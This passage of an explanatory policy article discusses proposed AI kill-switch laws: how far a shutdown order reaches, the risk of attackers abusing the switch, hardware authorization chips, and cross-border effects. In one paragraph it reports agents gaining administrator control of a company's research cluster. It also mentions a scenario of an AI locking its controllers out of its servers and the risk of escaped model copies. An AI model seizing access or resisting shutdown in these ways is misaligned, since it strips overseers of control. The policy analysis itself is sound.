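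The bill also leaves unclear how much an order would shut off. It refers to an "artificial intelligence system", which could mean a single model or a whole product such as ChatGPT. If it means the whole product, a hospital whose fallback is an older model in the same product could lose that model too. The FRONTIER Act is clearer because an order has to name the models it applies to. The order also covers modified versions of those models by default, but an older model could keep running unless the order named it.

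Others worry that attackers would use the switch. *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion piece in CyberScoop, argues that a required kill switch would build a weakness into banks, power grids and water systems that come to rely on AI agents. It compares the switch to the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt phone calls and data while giving the government a way in. A year later, researchers found a flaw that let others exploit it.

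The article acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because the Clipper Chip threatened the secrecy of messages while a kill switch threatens the availability of a service. The AI Kill Switch Act also leaves the switch with the company, so officials would order a shutdown rather than carry it out themselves. Developers of closed models can already stop their own services, and Anthropic took two models offline within hours in June without any such law.

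The objection is still partly right, because a good kill switch works quickly and everywhere. An attacker who stole its login could turn off the network guards at thousands of companies just before breaking in. The developer could require two people to approve a full shutdown, and keep the logins on computers that neither the model nor ordinary staff can reach. Waiting for the second person might take a few minutes, so requiring one makes less sense for cutting off a single suspicious agent.

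A rough calculation shows how secure the switch needs to be. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a real emergency in which a tested switch would save two hours, worth $5 billion at the earlier rate of $2.5 billion an hour. The switch is then worth $5 million a year on average. If a malicious shutdown costs $150 million, one every 30 years would cancel that benefit. Even one a century might outweigh it if attackers timed the shutdown to help a much more damaging attack.

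The CyberScoop article proposes mandatory red-teaming, stronger security requirements and clear liability instead of a shutdown switch. These measures could make emergencies rarer, and liability would give developers more reason to stop a model in time. But none of them stops an agent that is already attacking someone, so they would work better alongside a switch than in place of one.

The Clipper comparison fits better if the switch is in the hardware. Axios describes a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for AI chips that would run only with valid authorization. This might stop a stolen or escaped copy, which an order to the developer can't do. But a flaw in the authorization system could let an attacker turn off chips that run thousands of harmless models. The think tank says that existing versions of the technology would need to be made more secure first.

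Some critics think the danger is far-fetched. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes an AI that locks its controllers out of its own servers, and compares such scenarios to science fiction. It appeared on July 29, ten days after OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of one of the company's research clusters. OpenAI was still able to stop them, so the incident supports having a switch but is not evidence that doomsday is likely.

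### When an order crosses borders

The June order cut off Britain without warning, as a law firm's article in NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence* notes. Most governments can't do the same to the United States. Italy's action against ChatGPT in 2023, for example, cut off only users in Italy. A country without a leading AI developer can usually block a foreign model at home, but it can't stop that model from helping attackers elsewhere, or keep it running after another government orders it shut down.

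An official who counts only domestic costs may therefore make a poor decision for the world. In the earlier example, suppose that 60% of the $150 million cost of a shutdown falls abroad, while the catastrophe would happen entirely at home. The official counts only $60 million, which lowers the threshold from 0.3% to 0.12%, and might shut the model down too soon. If the catastrophe would mostly happen abroad, the official might wait too long.

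The AI Kill Switch Act requires a company to notify users of an order where practicable, but doesn't require the US government to consult other countries. The government could at least warn allied governments at the same time as the company, so that they could alert hospitals and power suppliers. An order could also exempt particular users abroad. The FRONTIER Act explicitly allows orders that apply only to certain people, uses or ways of getting access.

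The CyberScoop article raises the question of why any foreign government would want to run American agents that the United States could switch off. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the AI Kill Switch Act, argues that developers who can shut down their agents will win more customers. The article's doubt and Beall's argument may both be right, because a foreign hospital could welcome the developer's ability to shut down an agent and still dislike the US government's power to order a shutdown.

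But rejecting the bill wouldn't remove that power, since the government has already used export law to similar effect. A law with clear conditions and time limits might reassure foreign customers more than no new law. The FRONTIER Act would make its procedure the only legal way to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. This would help, though officials could still try to use another law by citing a different reason, such as espionage.

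Rasser suggests that allies start by accepting one another's security evaluations, building on an existing network of ten governments. If British and American testers both reproduced a jailbreak, for example, a shutdown order would be harder to dismiss as American politics. Agreeing on when to shut a model down would take longer, because the countries would still disagree about how much risk to accept.

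Until then, a hospital outside the United States has good reason to keep a fallback that no foreign government can turn off, such as its own staff and older software, or an open-weight model on its own computers. A foreign shutdown order would not stop the open-weight model, but if the model turned out to be dangerous, the hospital would have to discover this and switch it off itself.
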